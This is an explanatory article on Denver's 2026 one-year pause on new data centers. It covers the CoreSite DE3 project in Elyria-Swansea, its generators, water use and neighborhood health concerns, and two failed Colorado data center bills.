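# Denver's One-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers (2026)

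## What data centers are and how Denver regulated them before the pause

On May 18, 2026, the Denver City Council voted unanimously to stop accepting and processing applications for new data centers for one year while the city writes rules for them. This pause, called a moratorium, took effect on May 21 and covers permits and site development plans, according to The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months*. A site development plan is a detailed plan for a building and its lot that the city must approve before many large projects can start. In October, the mayor and the council named a 26-person working group to recommend the rules, as Booth and Lenz reported in *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium* (2026).

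Denver had had data centers for decades by then. It had no rules written for them.

### Inside a data center

A data center is a building whose main purpose is to house servers, the computers that store and process data for other machines. Email, online banking, video streaming and AI chatbots all run on servers. The servers stand in racks and run day and night, so a center draws electricity at a fairly steady rate. A center's size is usually measured by that rate, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. One megawatt would supply about 750 homes, according to figures in *Data Center Impacts on the Environment, Public Health, and Energy Costs*, a memorandum by the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026).

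The electricity comes from the utility's grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use. Customers expect their servers to keep running through a power cut, so operators also install batteries, which take over at once, and diesel generators, which start shortly after and can run as long as the fuel lasts. Much of this machinery may stand outside the building. In May, BirminghamWatch (2026), an Alabama news site, posted draft rules that list generators, substations, transformers, chillers, fuel tanks and batteries as "ancillary infrastructure", whether indoors or outdoors. Operators also run the generators for tests and maintenance, so neighbors are exposed to some diesel exhaust even in a year without a power cut.

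Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove before it damages the equipment. Cooling methods differ mainly in how they trade water against electricity. Air-cooled chillers consume no water but need a lot of power. Water-cooled chillers use less power, but they pass the heat to cooling towers, where water evaporates and leaves the local supply for good. Some centers draw in outside air, which works only where the climate is cold and dry. In newer designs, pipes carry liquid to the chips, and the system sprays water on its outdoor coolers only in hot weather. Vilonen and colleagues report that this combination uses little water or electricity.

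Engineers use one ratio to measure electricity use and another to measure water use. Power usage effectiveness is a data center's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers, so a perfect score is 1. Water use efficiency is the water a center consumes for each unit of electricity its computers use, and lower is also better. The trade-off between the two matters for regulation because a strict limit on water alone would push operators toward the chillers that use the most power.

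### Colocation, hyperscale and the demand from AI

Data centers differ in who owns the servers. In a colocation center, the building's owner rents space, power and cooling to many customers, who bring their own machines. A hyperscale center is far larger, often drawing hundreds of megawatts, and usually serves one technology company. Vilonen and colleagues note that these two types held 74 percent of U.S. servers in 2024. Most of the rest were in centers that companies run for themselves or in small "edge" sites near users.

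CoreSite, whose project set off the Denver dispute, is a colocation company. The first building of its new campus, CoreSite DE3 at 4900 N. Race Street, has a design capacity of 18 MW. In Seattle, four companies approached the city's electric utility about five large data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 MW, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Those centers would average about 74 MW each, roughly four times the capacity of the first CoreSite building.

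Data centers do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through thousands of chips, often for weeks, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model for users. It takes far less computing per request, but requests arrive continuously. Training centers can be built wherever power is cheap. Inference benefits from being close to users because the shorter distance reduces delay, which gives operators a reason to build in cities.

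CoreSite puts its own buildings in the second group. According to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium*, CoreSite spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski said that they do not train AI models and instead support the AI in products such as voice assistants and navigation apps. In an earlier release, the company had described the new building as partly a response to demand for AI. The two statements are compatible, but a colocation landlord is not the best source on this because its customers own the servers and decide what to run on them.

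AI has changed the scale of the data center industry. Around 2017, operators began installing servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI because they do many calculations at once, and electricity use climbed. Data centers used 1.9 percent of US electricity in 2018 and 4.4 percent in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, projected in 2024 that the share would reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. In January 2026, the real estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle forecast that the industry would double worldwide by 2030 (Oldham 2026, *As states spend millions to woo data centers*). Xcel Energy, which supplies Denver's electricity, expects data centers and other very large customers to make up two-thirds of its new demand.

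Such forecasts may include demand that never arrives, because a developer can propose the same project to several utilities at once and build it with only one. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had already paused or banned data centers by October 2026, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

### The data centers Denver already had

Sources give different counts of Denver's data centers. Alex Foster, a spokesperson for the city's planning department, told Axios in early March 2026 that 46 were operating. At the council's vote in May, Councilmember Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, one of the moratorium's sponsors, said there were 50, according to Government Technology's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*. Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026) also gave the higher figure in August. None of these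 sources explained the difference.

The two counts probably differ because they define a data center differently. Foster said that only five of the 46 centers fill entire buildings, which range from 53,000 to 188,000 square feet. The other 41 must share their buildings with other uses, so whoever counts them has to decide how large a server room must be to qualify. New construction is unlikely to explain the difference. In February the city knew of only one data center with a permit or under construction, CoreSite DE3, and it was not due to open until the summer.

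Statewide totals have the same weakness. The Colorado Sun (2026) counted 60 data centers in Colorado in February, and Vilonen and colleagues gave about 57 in March. If 46 of those 57 were in Denver, the rest of the state would have only 11. But Naked Denver's *Denver Moves to Pause New Data Center Proposals* lists eight large electricity users, seven of them outside the city, and mentions about ten more operators in the state. The statewide figures probably leave out many of the small sites that the city includes.

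Chris Hinds, who represents council district 10, told the council in May that his district has about half of Denver's data center space by floor area. The district includes central neighborhoods such as Union Station, Golden Triangle and Congress Park. The Center Square's *Denver plans to block development of new data centers* mentions one example, the Denver Gas and Electric Building, an older downtown building that now houses a CoreSite data center. Residents of central Denver have lived beside data centers for years, many of them presumably without noticing.

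Naked Denver, a small local website, calls CoreSite DE3 the first purpose-built data center in Denver in more than 20 years. If that is right, it helps explain why the city was unprepared. For two decades the industry had mostly moved into existing buildings, and planners working under the current zoning code, which dates from 2010, had not yet had to decide where a large new data center should go.

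### The gap in the zoning code

Denver's zoning code divides the city into districts, each with its own list of permitted uses. According to the American Planning Association's *Denver, CO, Zoning Code*, the same use can be lawful in an industrial district and unlawful in an open-space one. An applicant therefore needs to know which listed use a project falls under, but the code had no entry for data centers.

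Denver's zoning administrator decides how to treat a use that is missing from the code. Opponents have 15 days to appeal the decision to the Board of Adjustment, according to the City and County of Denver's *Denver Zoning Code* page. The planning office mentioned no such decision in its statements about CoreSite DE3. It told The Denver Gazette that staff had approved the project as "Wholesale Trade or Storage, General" in the General Industrial (I-B) district, according to *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers* (2026). At the May vote, Councilmember Kevin Flynn recalled the category as "storage and trade facilities", a label he thought did not describe the building at all.

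The category also determined how data centers were approved. General wholesale trade or storage is a use by right in the I-B district, which means that the code already allows it there. City staff check the plans against the written standards and approve them if they comply, without a planning board hearing or a council vote. Councilmember Darrell Watson, explaining this to angry residents in February, said that the city had no data center regulations in its code and that the moratorium would give it time to close that gap, as reported in The Denver Gazette's *Denver's Elyria-Swansea residents fight new data center* (2026).

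Denver reviewed data centers under the same general building rules as any other structure and had no energy or water rules specific to them. A data center that needed 18 MW could go through the same review as a warehouse of the same size that needed only lighting and loading docks. Planners would therefore have had little ground for refusing CoreSite DE3 over its electricity or water use.

Approval by right is useful because an owner can learn from the code what the city allows on a piece of land and build it without a political contest each time. Supporters of data centers also argue that governments should not single out one industry for extra rules it may not need, as Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules* reports from Alabama. But the case for approval by right depends on an earlier public decision that the use suits the district, which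 Denver had made for warehouses and wholesalers but never for data centers. Councilmember Paul Kashmann, another sponsor of the moratorium, conceded in March that the city had done too little to regulate data centers in advance.

Other cities also fit data centers into existing categories. Birmingham's ordinance classed them as a type of office. In Longmont, north of Denver, an applicant pointed out that the local code did not list data centers and argued that they were substantially similar to light industry (City of Longmont, *Interpretation 2025 004*, 2026). The same kind of building could therefore be classed as storage in one city and as an office in another, depending on which category an official or applicant thought closest.

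### Who controls what

A new entry in the zoning code would determine where data centers can be built and who must approve them. It would not address all of residents' objections, because four bodies hold the relevant powers.

Denver controls land use and building standards, so it can decide which districts may have data centers, how far they must be from homes and whether a project needs a public hearing. It can also use its building and energy codes to set requirements for the equipment inside. According to *Colorado Moratoria* (2026), a dataset of local pauses on infrastructure, Denver's bill raised the possibility of changes to the zoning, building, energy and green codes and other parts of the municipal code.

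The city can require water-saving cooling systems, but Denver Water, a public utility with its own board, is responsible for supplying the water and planning for future demand. Its chief executive, Alan Salazar, said in February 2026 that the utility needed to fully understand how data centers affect water delivery and supply, and that it would continue to assess them.

The state is mainly responsible for regulating air pollution from the generators. The Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment issued the construction permit for the 14 diesel generators at CoreSite DE3. Oldham reports that the permit lets the company run only two engines at a time and limits each engine to 25 hours of non-emergency use a year. Denver still has some influence through zoning, since the distance between generators and homes is a land-use question.

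The city has the least power over the price of electricity. The state Public Utilities Commission (PUC) regulates the rates and services of Xcel Energy, an investor-owned utility, and reviews its plans for new infrastructure. Partly because of data centers, Xcel has proposed a plan that could add more than 6,000 MW of generation, which would be the largest such purchase the PUC has ever approved. When the mayor and council announced the moratorium plan in February, they included "affordability for ratepayers" among the topics the city would review. Denver can limit how much electricity a new building wastes, but it cannot set the rate Xcel charges a data center or decide how much of the cost of new power plants is added to household bills. The legislature could have written statewide rules on such matters, but it passed neither of two competing data center bills in the spring of 2026, which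 left the question with the PUC.

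## 2024 to February 2026: the CoreSite data center in Elyria-Swansea

The data center that exposed the gap in Denver's zoning code stands on the site of a former concrete plant in Elyria-Swansea, a working-class and largely Latino neighborhood north of downtown. CoreSite, a Denver-based subsidiary of the cell-tower company American Tower, bought the land for $33.5 million in 2022, according to CPR News' *Does the AI boom threaten local air quality?* (2025). CoreSite already ran two data centers in central Denver and wanted the third close to them and to its customers. Spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told CPR News that the land was one of the few undeveloped parcels in the city with suitable zoning.

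CoreSite planned three buildings, DE3, DE4 and DE5. On July 31, 2024, the investment firm Stonepeak (2024) announced a joint venture with CoreSite to finance and build DE3. Stonepeak expected to hold 85 percent of the equity, while CoreSite would hold the rest and operate the building.

### The request for a $9 million tax break

CoreSite also sought a tax break from the city, negotiating a 15-year deal with Denver Economic Development & Opportunity, the city's business office. Denver would have returned half of the sales and use taxes from building and equipping the campus, up to a total of $9 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *CoreSite seeks tax agreement for Denver data center*. In a presentation, the office forecast up to $2.25 billion of investment, up to 75 permanent jobs and more than $200 million in local tax revenue over 20 years, 9News reported.

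The deal needed the full council's approval but never got out of committee. Members questioned the office's staff for more than an hour in August 2024 and then postponed their vote twice, according to Government Technology's *Denver Data Center Won’t Pursue Tax Breaks Amid Concern*. They doubted that the city should subsidize a heavy user of water and electricity while trying to save both. Air pollution came up only briefly, at a hearing in October. Erick Bromfield, a CoreSite vice president, told the committee that a data center was not very different from a big office building "99% of the time". Councilmember Sarah Parady later told CPR News that she could not see the logic of giving a tax credit to such a heavy user of water and electricity. CoreSite withdrew the request a few weeks after the October hearing.

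The $200 million revenue forecast covered all three buildings and included taxes that CoreSite's customers would pay, presumably in large part on the servers they installed. CoreSite's community page now gives the same figure for DE3, which has less than a third of the campus's floor space. The company says its own operations generated a little over $5 million in city taxes during more than 20 years in Denver, excluding taxes its customers paid, so nearly all of the promised revenue would have to come from customers filling the buildings with taxable equipment. The forecast of 75 jobs was also for the whole campus, and CoreSite plans to hire about 20 long-term employees for DE3.

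Losing the tax break did not stop the project. Ruszkowski said that it would have a "meaningful impact" on the finances but that CoreSite would build the first phase anyway. She added that city support would be crucial for later phases. The Gazette (2026) reported that in May 2026, Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to the neighborhood for not stopping the data center when the request came in. However, the request concerned only the tax break, not permission to build.

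### Approval without a hearing

City staff made the remaining local decisions. They approved the site development plan in March 2025, according to Denver7's *Data Center could use more power than DIA*. The plan covers all three buildings, but the city has issued permits only for DE3. *CoreSite Denver (DE3)*, a listing in the industry directory Data Center Map, dates the groundbreaking to June 2025.

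Pam Valenza is the chief health officer of Tepeyac Community Health Center, a nonprofit clinic less than a block from the site. She told CPR News that she had thought the excavators were there to build a long-planned home for low-income seniors. In the summer of 2025, she learned from a social media post that they were building a data center.

CoreSite held two public meetings with Councilmember Darrell Watson, in June and October 2024. Ana Varela, an organizer with the neighborhood group GES Coalition, attended the October meeting and said the company did not fully address questions about light, noise and air pollution. When organizers followed up in writing, CoreSite replied that the center would meet all zoning and air quality requirements and that its generators would not run "often".

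Oldham reports that State Senator Julie Gonzales, who represents the area, told a legislative hearing in March 2026 that even local council members "had no idea what was taking place". That overstates the case, since a council committee had discussed the campus's electricity and water use at length in 2024 and Watson had helped host the public meetings. The residents' complaint about the process has a firmer basis, because the building was a use by right and nothing neighbors said at the meetings could have changed the decision.

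### How large the project is

Published figures for the project differ, mostly because they measure different things.

| | DE3 | All three buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 170,000 to 180,000 sq ft | 590,000 to 600,000 sq ft |
| Data center space within it | 97,000 sq ft | 322,000 sq ft |
| Power for computers | 18 MW | 60 MW |
| Total power at full load | about 20 to 23 MW (estimate) | 65 to 75 MW |
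| Water at full load | 230,000 to 275,000 gallons a day | 805,000 gallons a day |
| Expected average water use | 115,000 gallons a day | no figure |

CoreSite's October 2025 press release announced a 180,000-square-foot building for DE3, but the company's sales sheet (*Denver DE3*) and current community page give about 170,000. The lower figure is probably closer to the finished building, since the community page is the most recent of the three sources. Early news reports of a 97,000-square-foot building match the directory's figure for data center space alone.

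The power figures differ because some leave out cooling and electrical losses. CoreSite's 18 MW and 60 MW are "critical" megawatts, the industry's term for power that reaches the computers. *Community Questions*, CoreSite's information sheet for residents, lists 66 MW for the three buildings at full load, while news reports give 65 to 75 MW. Those totals imply a power usage effectiveness of about 1.1 to 1.25. At the same ratio, DE3 would draw 20 to 23 MW, roughly half of what Denver International Airport uses, and the full campus would use more than the airport.

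At the February 2026 meeting, Morey Wolfson, an energy analyst who once worked at the Public Utilities Commission, warned that the three buildings would use roughly 200 MW in total, as much power as the city of Boulder. That is three times CoreSite's figure of 66 MW, so someone may have mistaken the campus total for the size of each building.

CoreSite says its data centers use, on average, about half the power and water they are designed for. It does not expect to need DE4 or DE5 before 2030.

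### Water and cooling

DE3 is water-cooled, and the state's air permit lists its five cooling towers. CoreSite says it usually chooses water cooling to save power, and that it has an agreement with Denver Water for the supply. At full load the building would use 230,000 gallons a day. In 2025, CPR News reported a maximum of 275,000 gallons, and neither source explains the difference. Oldham compares the lower figure with the daily use of 4,600 residential customers.

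The company expects DE3 to use 115,000 gallons on an average day. That is exactly half of the maximum, so the figure appears to come from the company's 50 percent rule of thumb rather than a forecast for this building and its customers. CoreSite also says about 75 percent of the cooling water evaporates and "returns to the natural water cycle" as precipitation, but Denver's supply would still lose that water, about 86,000 gallons on an average day.

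### The 14 diesel generators

The most detailed public document on DE3 is the Colorado Air Pollution Control Division's *Construction Permit* (2025), issued on July 17. It covers 14 Kohler diesel engines of 5,040 horsepower each. They meet the federal Tier 2 emission standard, which allows more pollution than the newer Tier 4 standard. Federal rules permit Tier 2 engines for emergency power, and Oldham reports that most backup generators at American data centers are Tier 2.

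The permit caps the number of hours for tests and maintenance and allows both only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. CoreSite may not use the engines to lower its electricity bill or sell power to the grid unless it applies again and meets the Tier 4 standard. Ruszkowski expects each generator to run less than 50 hours a year and says those at the company's other Denver sites average as few as 10.

The permit allows each engine to run 500 hours a year, but a separate limit on fuel is much stricter. The 14 engines together may burn 181,679 gallons of diesel a year, which would last about 54 hours at full load. In a power cut the fuel would last longer, because the engines can produce about 50 MW together and DE3 needs less than half of that. The fuel limit also keeps emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone, to 24.9 tons a year. The state requires the whole site to stay below 25 tons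 and classes it as a "synthetic minor source", which means CoreSite avoids the stricter rules for major polluters by accepting limits on how much it runs its equipment.

DE3 is in what Colorado calls a Cumulatively Impacted Community, a place that already has several environmental burdens, and in a region with a history of excessive ozone. Either condition requires a new polluter to use "reasonably available control technology". The Colorado Air Pollution Control Division decided that the ordinary federal standards for emergency diesel engines satisfied that requirement, so the neighborhood's status did not lead to cleaner engines.

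### A neighborhood with a long history of pollution

A half-built home for low-income seniors stands yards from the generators. The Tepeyac clinic, the affordable apartments above it and Elyria Park are across the street. Bucket List Community News quotes a critic who puts the data center 75 feet from the senior home and within 150 feet of the park, a recreation center, the apartments and the clinic.

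CoreSite says it did not know about the senior home at first because the city permitted DE3 a year earlier. Valenza described the home as the last phase of a redevelopment planned long before, which is compatible with CoreSite's account. Ruszkowski told CPR News that the generators face inward, away from the neighborhood, and that nearby industrial businesses run diesel engines far more often than DE3 will.

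Smelters began refining metal ores in Elyria-Swansea in the 1870s. They contaminated soil and groundwater across about 4.5 square miles, now the Vasquez Boulevard/I-70 site in Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up the country's worst toxic sites. Railroads, factories and highways followed. Residents fought the widening of Interstate 70 on air quality grounds but lost, and the state finished the work in 2023. The Colorado Sun lists the Suncor oil refinery, a Purina pet food plant and an Xcel gas-fired power station among the other pollution sources nearby. Industry and commerce take up more than two-thirds of the land in Globeville and Elyria-Swansea, compared with a third in Denver as a whole.

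As part of a legal settlement over the highway, the state paid for a health study, which came out in February 2025. The researchers confirmed that the neighborhood's rate of hospital admissions for asthma was significantly higher than Denver's average, and concluded that air pollution had probably contributed to higher rates of childhood asthma. According to Oldham, CoreSite's filing with the state health department shows that residents are exposed to more toxic air pollutants than people in 93 percent of Colorado's census tracts, and that the area ranks at the very top for particulate pollution. KGNU's *The community of Denver neighbors organizing against a data center* reports that life expectancy is shorter than in the surrounding neighborhoods.

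These figures all predate DE3's opening, so they cannot show that a data center harms anyone, but they do show that any additional exhaust will reach people who already have more asthma than most of Denver. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, who studies the health effects of data centers, told CPR News that developers should analyze those effects before they choose a site. CoreSite, however, bought the land for DE3 three years before it received its air permit.

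### What the GES Coalition demanded

The GES Coalition is a membership organization that also runs a land trust for affordable housing. On February 13, 2026, residents working with it sent CoreSite a "Good Neighbor Proposal" signed by 215 people living near the site. They wanted a binding contract, with penalties, that neighbors could enforce if public agencies failed to act. The coalition set out its terms in El Semanario (2026), a Denver newspaper, and CoreSite has since responded publicly to some of them.

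On electricity, residents wanted CoreSite and its customers to pay for every grid upgrade the campus required. They also wanted the company to build any new substation the campus needed before drawing more power. The two sides are fairly close. CoreSite says it would pay the full cost of a substation and of the upgrades directly attributable to it. But it would build the substation only along with DE4 and DE5, and until then DE3 will draw power from two existing Xcel substations.

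Residents and CoreSite are further apart on the generators. Residents demanded Tier 4 engines or better, independent air monitors at the fence, and a public display of the readings. CoreSite has kept the Tier 2 engines and points to its state permit as the safeguard. Residents also asked for binding limits on water use and monthly reports on the water the center takes in and discharges. CoreSite has published its expected average water use, but it could exceed that figure without penalty.

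Residents also demanded a ban on customers that would use the building for mass surveillance, deportation operations or military decision systems. Such a ban would be unusual for a colocation company, and CoreSite expects state and local government agencies to be among its customers.

CoreSite says its Elyria-Swansea facility is not an AI data center. According to the company, that term refers to hyperscale buildings, which companies often use to train AI models, and CoreSite's facilities do not train any. But when Ruszkowski explained the choice of site to CPR News in 2025, she said that customers in the Denver area expected AI-generated responses as quickly as possible. Generating those responses is inference rather than training. The distinction matters less to the neighbors than the building's size, since servers need power and cooling for either.

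The company also points to the nearly $743,000 it spent on removing asbestos from the site and the $50,000 it spent on a game room and a computer room for local youth. It has promised wider sidewalks, a public plaza and 75 trees. These are improvements, but they do not meet the demands for limits and monitoring.

### The meeting of February 24, 2026

The coalition had given CoreSite until 5 p.m. on February 24 to reply in writing and to name the people with authority to negotiate. A public meeting was to begin half an hour later. Alfonso Espino, a coalition organizer, said it had taken months to get the company to agree to attend.

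CoreSite withdrew from the town hall that day. In a statement to The Denver Gazette, it cited "some developments over the weekend" and the safety of its staff. A spokesperson told Denver7 that social media conversations about the event had worried the company's leaders, but gave no details (*Data center developer skips out on Denver town hall*). Axios reported that Espino called the company's absence "a really big slap in the face".

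Hundreds of residents came anyway and, with Watson moderating, questioned representatives of Denver Water, Xcel Energy, the city planning department and the state health department. The health officials said they did not know all the health and environmental effects of data centers and were studying them. Residents asked how the project could have gone so far without a public decision. Espino asked why planners had not called for a large development review (a separate city process for big projects) and why the city was not discussing an outright refusal of the second and third buildings.

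The mayor and council members had announced their plan for a moratorium the day before, but the moratorium would not stop work on DE3. Hamilton Nickoloff, a candidate for Watson's council seat, told the meeting that the neighborhood would be forced to accept at least one data center. Residents had to rely on the state's permit for DE3 and on whatever they could negotiate with CoreSite.

### The agreement and the building since then

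CoreSite did not sign the coalition's proposal and instead entered city-sponsored mediation. Ruszkowski told Axios in early March that the company wanted a binding agreement with residents. CoreSite's *DE3 Construction Update* (2026) reported on June 25 that the company was still working toward one. In mid-November, CoreSite wrote on its community page that it had been "exploring" an agreement for most of the year. The two sides had evidently signed nothing by then, nine months after the residents' deadline.

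Construction of DE3 ran late. CoreSite had planned to finish the building in the summer of 2026. In its June 25 update, the company said that it was about to test the generators "in preparation for building completion" and would later have to run them under load, one of the last steps in construction, although The Colorado Sun reported in June that the first phase was complete. In August, Denver7 described the building as nearly complete, and by mid-November CoreSite was giving late 2026 as the opening date. The company had installed six generators by June and plans to have 14 once the building is fully fitted out.

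## January to May 2026: the city drafts a pause while two state bills fail

On February 23, 2026, the day before residents met to discuss CoreSite DE3, Mayor Mike Johnston and council members announced they would seek a moratorium on new data centers. The city would use the pause to review its zoning, its rules on land, energy and water use, and the effect of data centers on electricity bills. It promised to consult residents, climate experts and the industry. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, told The Denver Gazette that it appreciated the city's "deliberate and collaborative" approach.

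The energy journalist Allen Best suggested in Big Pivots' *How to View Denver's Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers* that DE3 had prompted the announcement. Elsewhere in Colorado, Larimer County had already paused new data centers in January, and Logan County, in the rural northeast, had just replaced its own pause with permanent rules.

### From several months to one year

Denver7 reported that Johnston expected the work on the rules to take "several months", and The Denver Gazette used the same phrase for the length of the pause. By March 2, Axios described the plan as a one-year moratorium. News reports from those weeks do not explain the change. The two periods could both be right if the shorter one covered only the review, since the city would still have to draft code changes, hold hearings on them and adopt them.

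Several months was a plausible estimate for writing rules. Logan County began its pause on October 21, 2025, and had data center regulations in force by February 17. Denver's task was wider, because it was considering changes to its building and energy codes as well as its zoning. The draft ordinance limited the pause to one year but also had an alternative end date, apparently tied to the adoption of new rules, according to *Colorado Moratoria*, so the pause could end early.

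### Where the mayor and council members differed

Johnston wanted Denver to keep building data centers. In a video recorded outside the Denver Gas and Electric Building, he said the aim was rules that would let the city build them and still protect its values. The Center Square reported that he called Denver both "pro-business" and "pro-climate" and said it could become a world headquarters for technology and one of the first cities to run entirely on renewable power. He had a budget gap of about $200 million to close and was counting on AI to save the city money and bring in revenue.

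Councilmember Paul Kashmann backed the pause but said in the joint announcement that "there remains distance between the Mayor's view and mine". He wanted to find out whether regulations "will or will not" make more data centers possible in Denver, according to Westword's *Denver Mayor Wants to Pull the Plug on New Data Centers…for Now*. He told Plautz (2026), in *The data center debate comes to Denver*, that the city first had to decide whether more data centers could fit there, and only then what limits they would need.

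At a town hall the week before the announcement, Councilmember Stacie Gilmore, who represents northeast Denver, had already called for a ban on data centers, saying they turned nearby well water brown. That argument is weak in Denver, where Denver Water supplies the homes. The supporters of a pause held widely different positions, but all three could support a moratorium bill because it postponed the question that divided them.

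### The path of Council Bill 26-0431

The council's Community Planning and Housing Committee approved the bill for filing on March 31. It covered "certain permit and site development plan applications" that proposed a data center as the primary use. On April 13 the full council ordered the bill published, which completed the first of two readings and set a public hearing for May 18. Grigsby (2026) had reported the same timetable just before the April 13 meeting.

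tldrgov's *Mayor-Council* (2026) lists the moratorium as "passed" in its summary of an April 7 meeting. However, the council's April 27 agenda, reproduced in tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), still lists the bill as pending for May 18. The April 7 meeting was an intermediate step, and the council did not enact the moratorium that day.

The city announced the pause 87 days before it took effect, so a developer could have tried to file an application under the old rules, but there is no sign that anyone did. In February, city officials said they knew of no planned data centers in Denver other than CoreSite's. After the vote in May, The Gazette reported that DE3 was still the only permitted data center under construction and mentioned no new applications. Neither statement rules out an application that was still under review. CoreSite, the only company with known plans, had little reason to hurry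 because it did not expect to need its next two buildings before 2030.

A separate bill, due for a hearing on May 4, would extend how long site development plans stay valid. That could matter to CoreSite because the plan city staff approved in March 2025 covers all three of its buildings.

### HB26-1030: tax exemptions with conditions

While the city drafted its pause, state legislators considered two bills with nearly opposite aims. Representative Alex Valdez, a Denver Democrat, introduced House Bill 26-1030 on January 14 to attract data centers with tax exemptions. At least 37 states already offered data centers tax incentives. Industry leaders told The Denver Gazette that Colorado's lack of one was a big reason none of the eight data center developers headquartered in the state was investing there.

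CoreSite, one of those companies, is an exception, because it was building DE3 even after it gave up its request for a city tax break. But CoreSite's customers want their servers nearby, whereas a developer of hyperscale centers can compare sites across several states and is more likely to respond to a tax exemption. Even so, QTS built Colorado's only hyperscale center, in Aurora, without such a state exemption.

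The bill would have freed approved data centers from all state sales and use tax on their infrastructure for 20 years. Operators could then apply for another ten. This was a large benefit for an industry that spends heavily on equipment. To qualify, an operator had to promise to:

- invest at least $250 million within five years and break ground within two
- create jobs paying on average at least 110 percent of the county average, and meet the state's wage and apprenticeship standards for construction
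- obtain an energy efficiency certification and adopt measures to manage water use
- use backup generators that met federal standards or a low-emission alternative.

The bill set no minimum number of jobs. The generator condition might also have changed little, since the Tier 2 diesel engines at DE3 already meet federal rules for emergency power.

A new nine-member state authority would have approved the exemptions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Data Center & Utility Modernization* (2026), two members would have come from data center development, one from the construction trades and one from the contractors who build the centers. If an operator broke its commitments, the authority could have revoked its exemption and made it repay the tax.

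The local electric utility also had to determine that a project would not impose "unreasonable" costs on other customers. This was a weak safeguard, because the utility would also be selling the project its electricity. Another part of the bill let utilities ask the PUC to approve new power supplies for very large customers. In plans submitted before the end of 2029, utilities would have to aim for a 3-to-1 ratio of carbon-free power to power from sources that emit carbon dioxide. From 2040, all the new supply would have to be renewable.

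Denver would have kept its powers over land use and the environment, along with its sales tax on data centers unless it chose to waive the tax.

### SB26-102: renewable power and protection for other customers

Senator Cathy Kipp of Fort Collins and Representative Kyle Brown of Louisville, both Democrats, sponsored the rival Senate Bill 26-102. It offered no tax breaks and applied to new data centers with a peak demand above 30 MW, or to groups of new data centers with a combined peak demand above 60 MW. DE3, at an estimated 20 to 23 MW, would have been too small on its own. The bill would have covered CoreSite's full 66 MW campus if regulators had counted its three buildings as one group of new data centers.

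From 2031, operators would have had to obtain enough renewable electricity to cover their entire annual use. The bill also introduced hourly matching, which requires renewable supply in the same hour that the data center uses the power. Under an annual rule, an operator can buy extra solar power at noon to offset electricity from a gas plant at night. Hourly matching doesn't allow this, so operators usually have to add wind power or batteries. The PUC would have had until June 2030 to decide whether 100 percent hourly matching was feasible and, if not, to set the highest percentage that was.

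To protect other customers, the bill required large data centers to sign contracts of at least 15 years or pay upfront. Either way, it required them to cover the utility's full cost of supplying them, including the cost of keeping the grid reliable. It barred utilities from offering them "economic development rates", discounts meant to attract businesses. From 2028, operators would have reported their electricity and water use to the state health department, which would have compiled an annual report for legislators.

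Several other provisions resembled what the GES Coalition was demanding from CoreSite:

- Diesel backup generators had to meet the strict Tier 4 standard, and operators first had to test alternatives that burn no fuel.
- Cities and counties could no longer treat a large data center as a use by right.
- In a "disproportionately impacted community", a state category for places with heavy environmental or social burdens, the developer had to pay for an independent study of the combined effects of pollution.
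- Before applying for a permit in such a community, the developer also had to sign a binding and public agreement with residents.

If the study had found harm, the local government would only have had to consider whether the proposed remedies were sufficient, and residents would not have had a veto.

### What the bills would have cost the state

Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan staff, published final estimates in June, after both bills had died. The figures below come from its *HB 26-1030* (2026) and *SB 26-102* (2026) and are for state budget years, which begin in July.

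| | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB26-1030: sales and use tax lost | $4.4 million | $29.0 million | $59.1 million |
| HB26-1030: added state spending | $0.7 million | $0.6 million | $0.5 to $0.6 million |
| SB26-102: added state spending | $0.7 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |

The tax loss is uncertain. Staff assumed that three data centers would qualify in 2027, five in 2028 and seven in 2029, with an average investment of $500 million each. They used Illinois as a comparison, where a similar exemption had drawn more investment than companies first promised. The exemption's cost depends on how many of these centers would have come without it, since the state loses no tax revenue on equipment that would otherwise have gone to Wyoming or Utah.

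HB26-1030 would also have reduced tax credits for low-income families. Colorado increases two credits, the family affordability credit and an expanded earned income credit, when state revenue grows fast enough. By reducing revenue, the data center exemption would have shrunk those credits by an estimated $105.8 million in 2027–28, more than three times the tax that data centers would have saved that year. The bill therefore appeared to raise state revenue by about $77 million, which staff expected the state to owe taxpayers as refunds under its constitutional revenue limit.

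### Backers, opponents and the attempt to merge the bills

The Data Grid Consortium, a coalition of data center developers, supported HB26-1030, as did unions representing the electricians and pipefitters who would build the centers. Environmental groups, including Conservation Colorado and Earthjustice, supported SB26-102. So did AARP Colorado, which was worried about older residents' electricity bills. The industry argued that SB26-102 was too restrictive for buildings that need power around the clock. The dispute split Democratic lawmakers throughout the session, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers kill bid to regulate data center industry* (2026).

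In a poll that Conservation Colorado commissioned in April, 91 percent of 800 likely voters wanted "common-sense rules" to protect the public from "unrestricted data center growth". Few people would object to rules described that way. The result shows that voters were uneasy about data centers, but not whether they wanted hourly matching or any other specific part of SB26-102.

Neither bill had enough votes. A Senate committee heard testimony on SB26-102 on March 18 but did not vote. House Majority Leader Monica Duran, an original sponsor of HB26-1030, took her name off the bill in April and said she preferred to negotiate behind the scenes.

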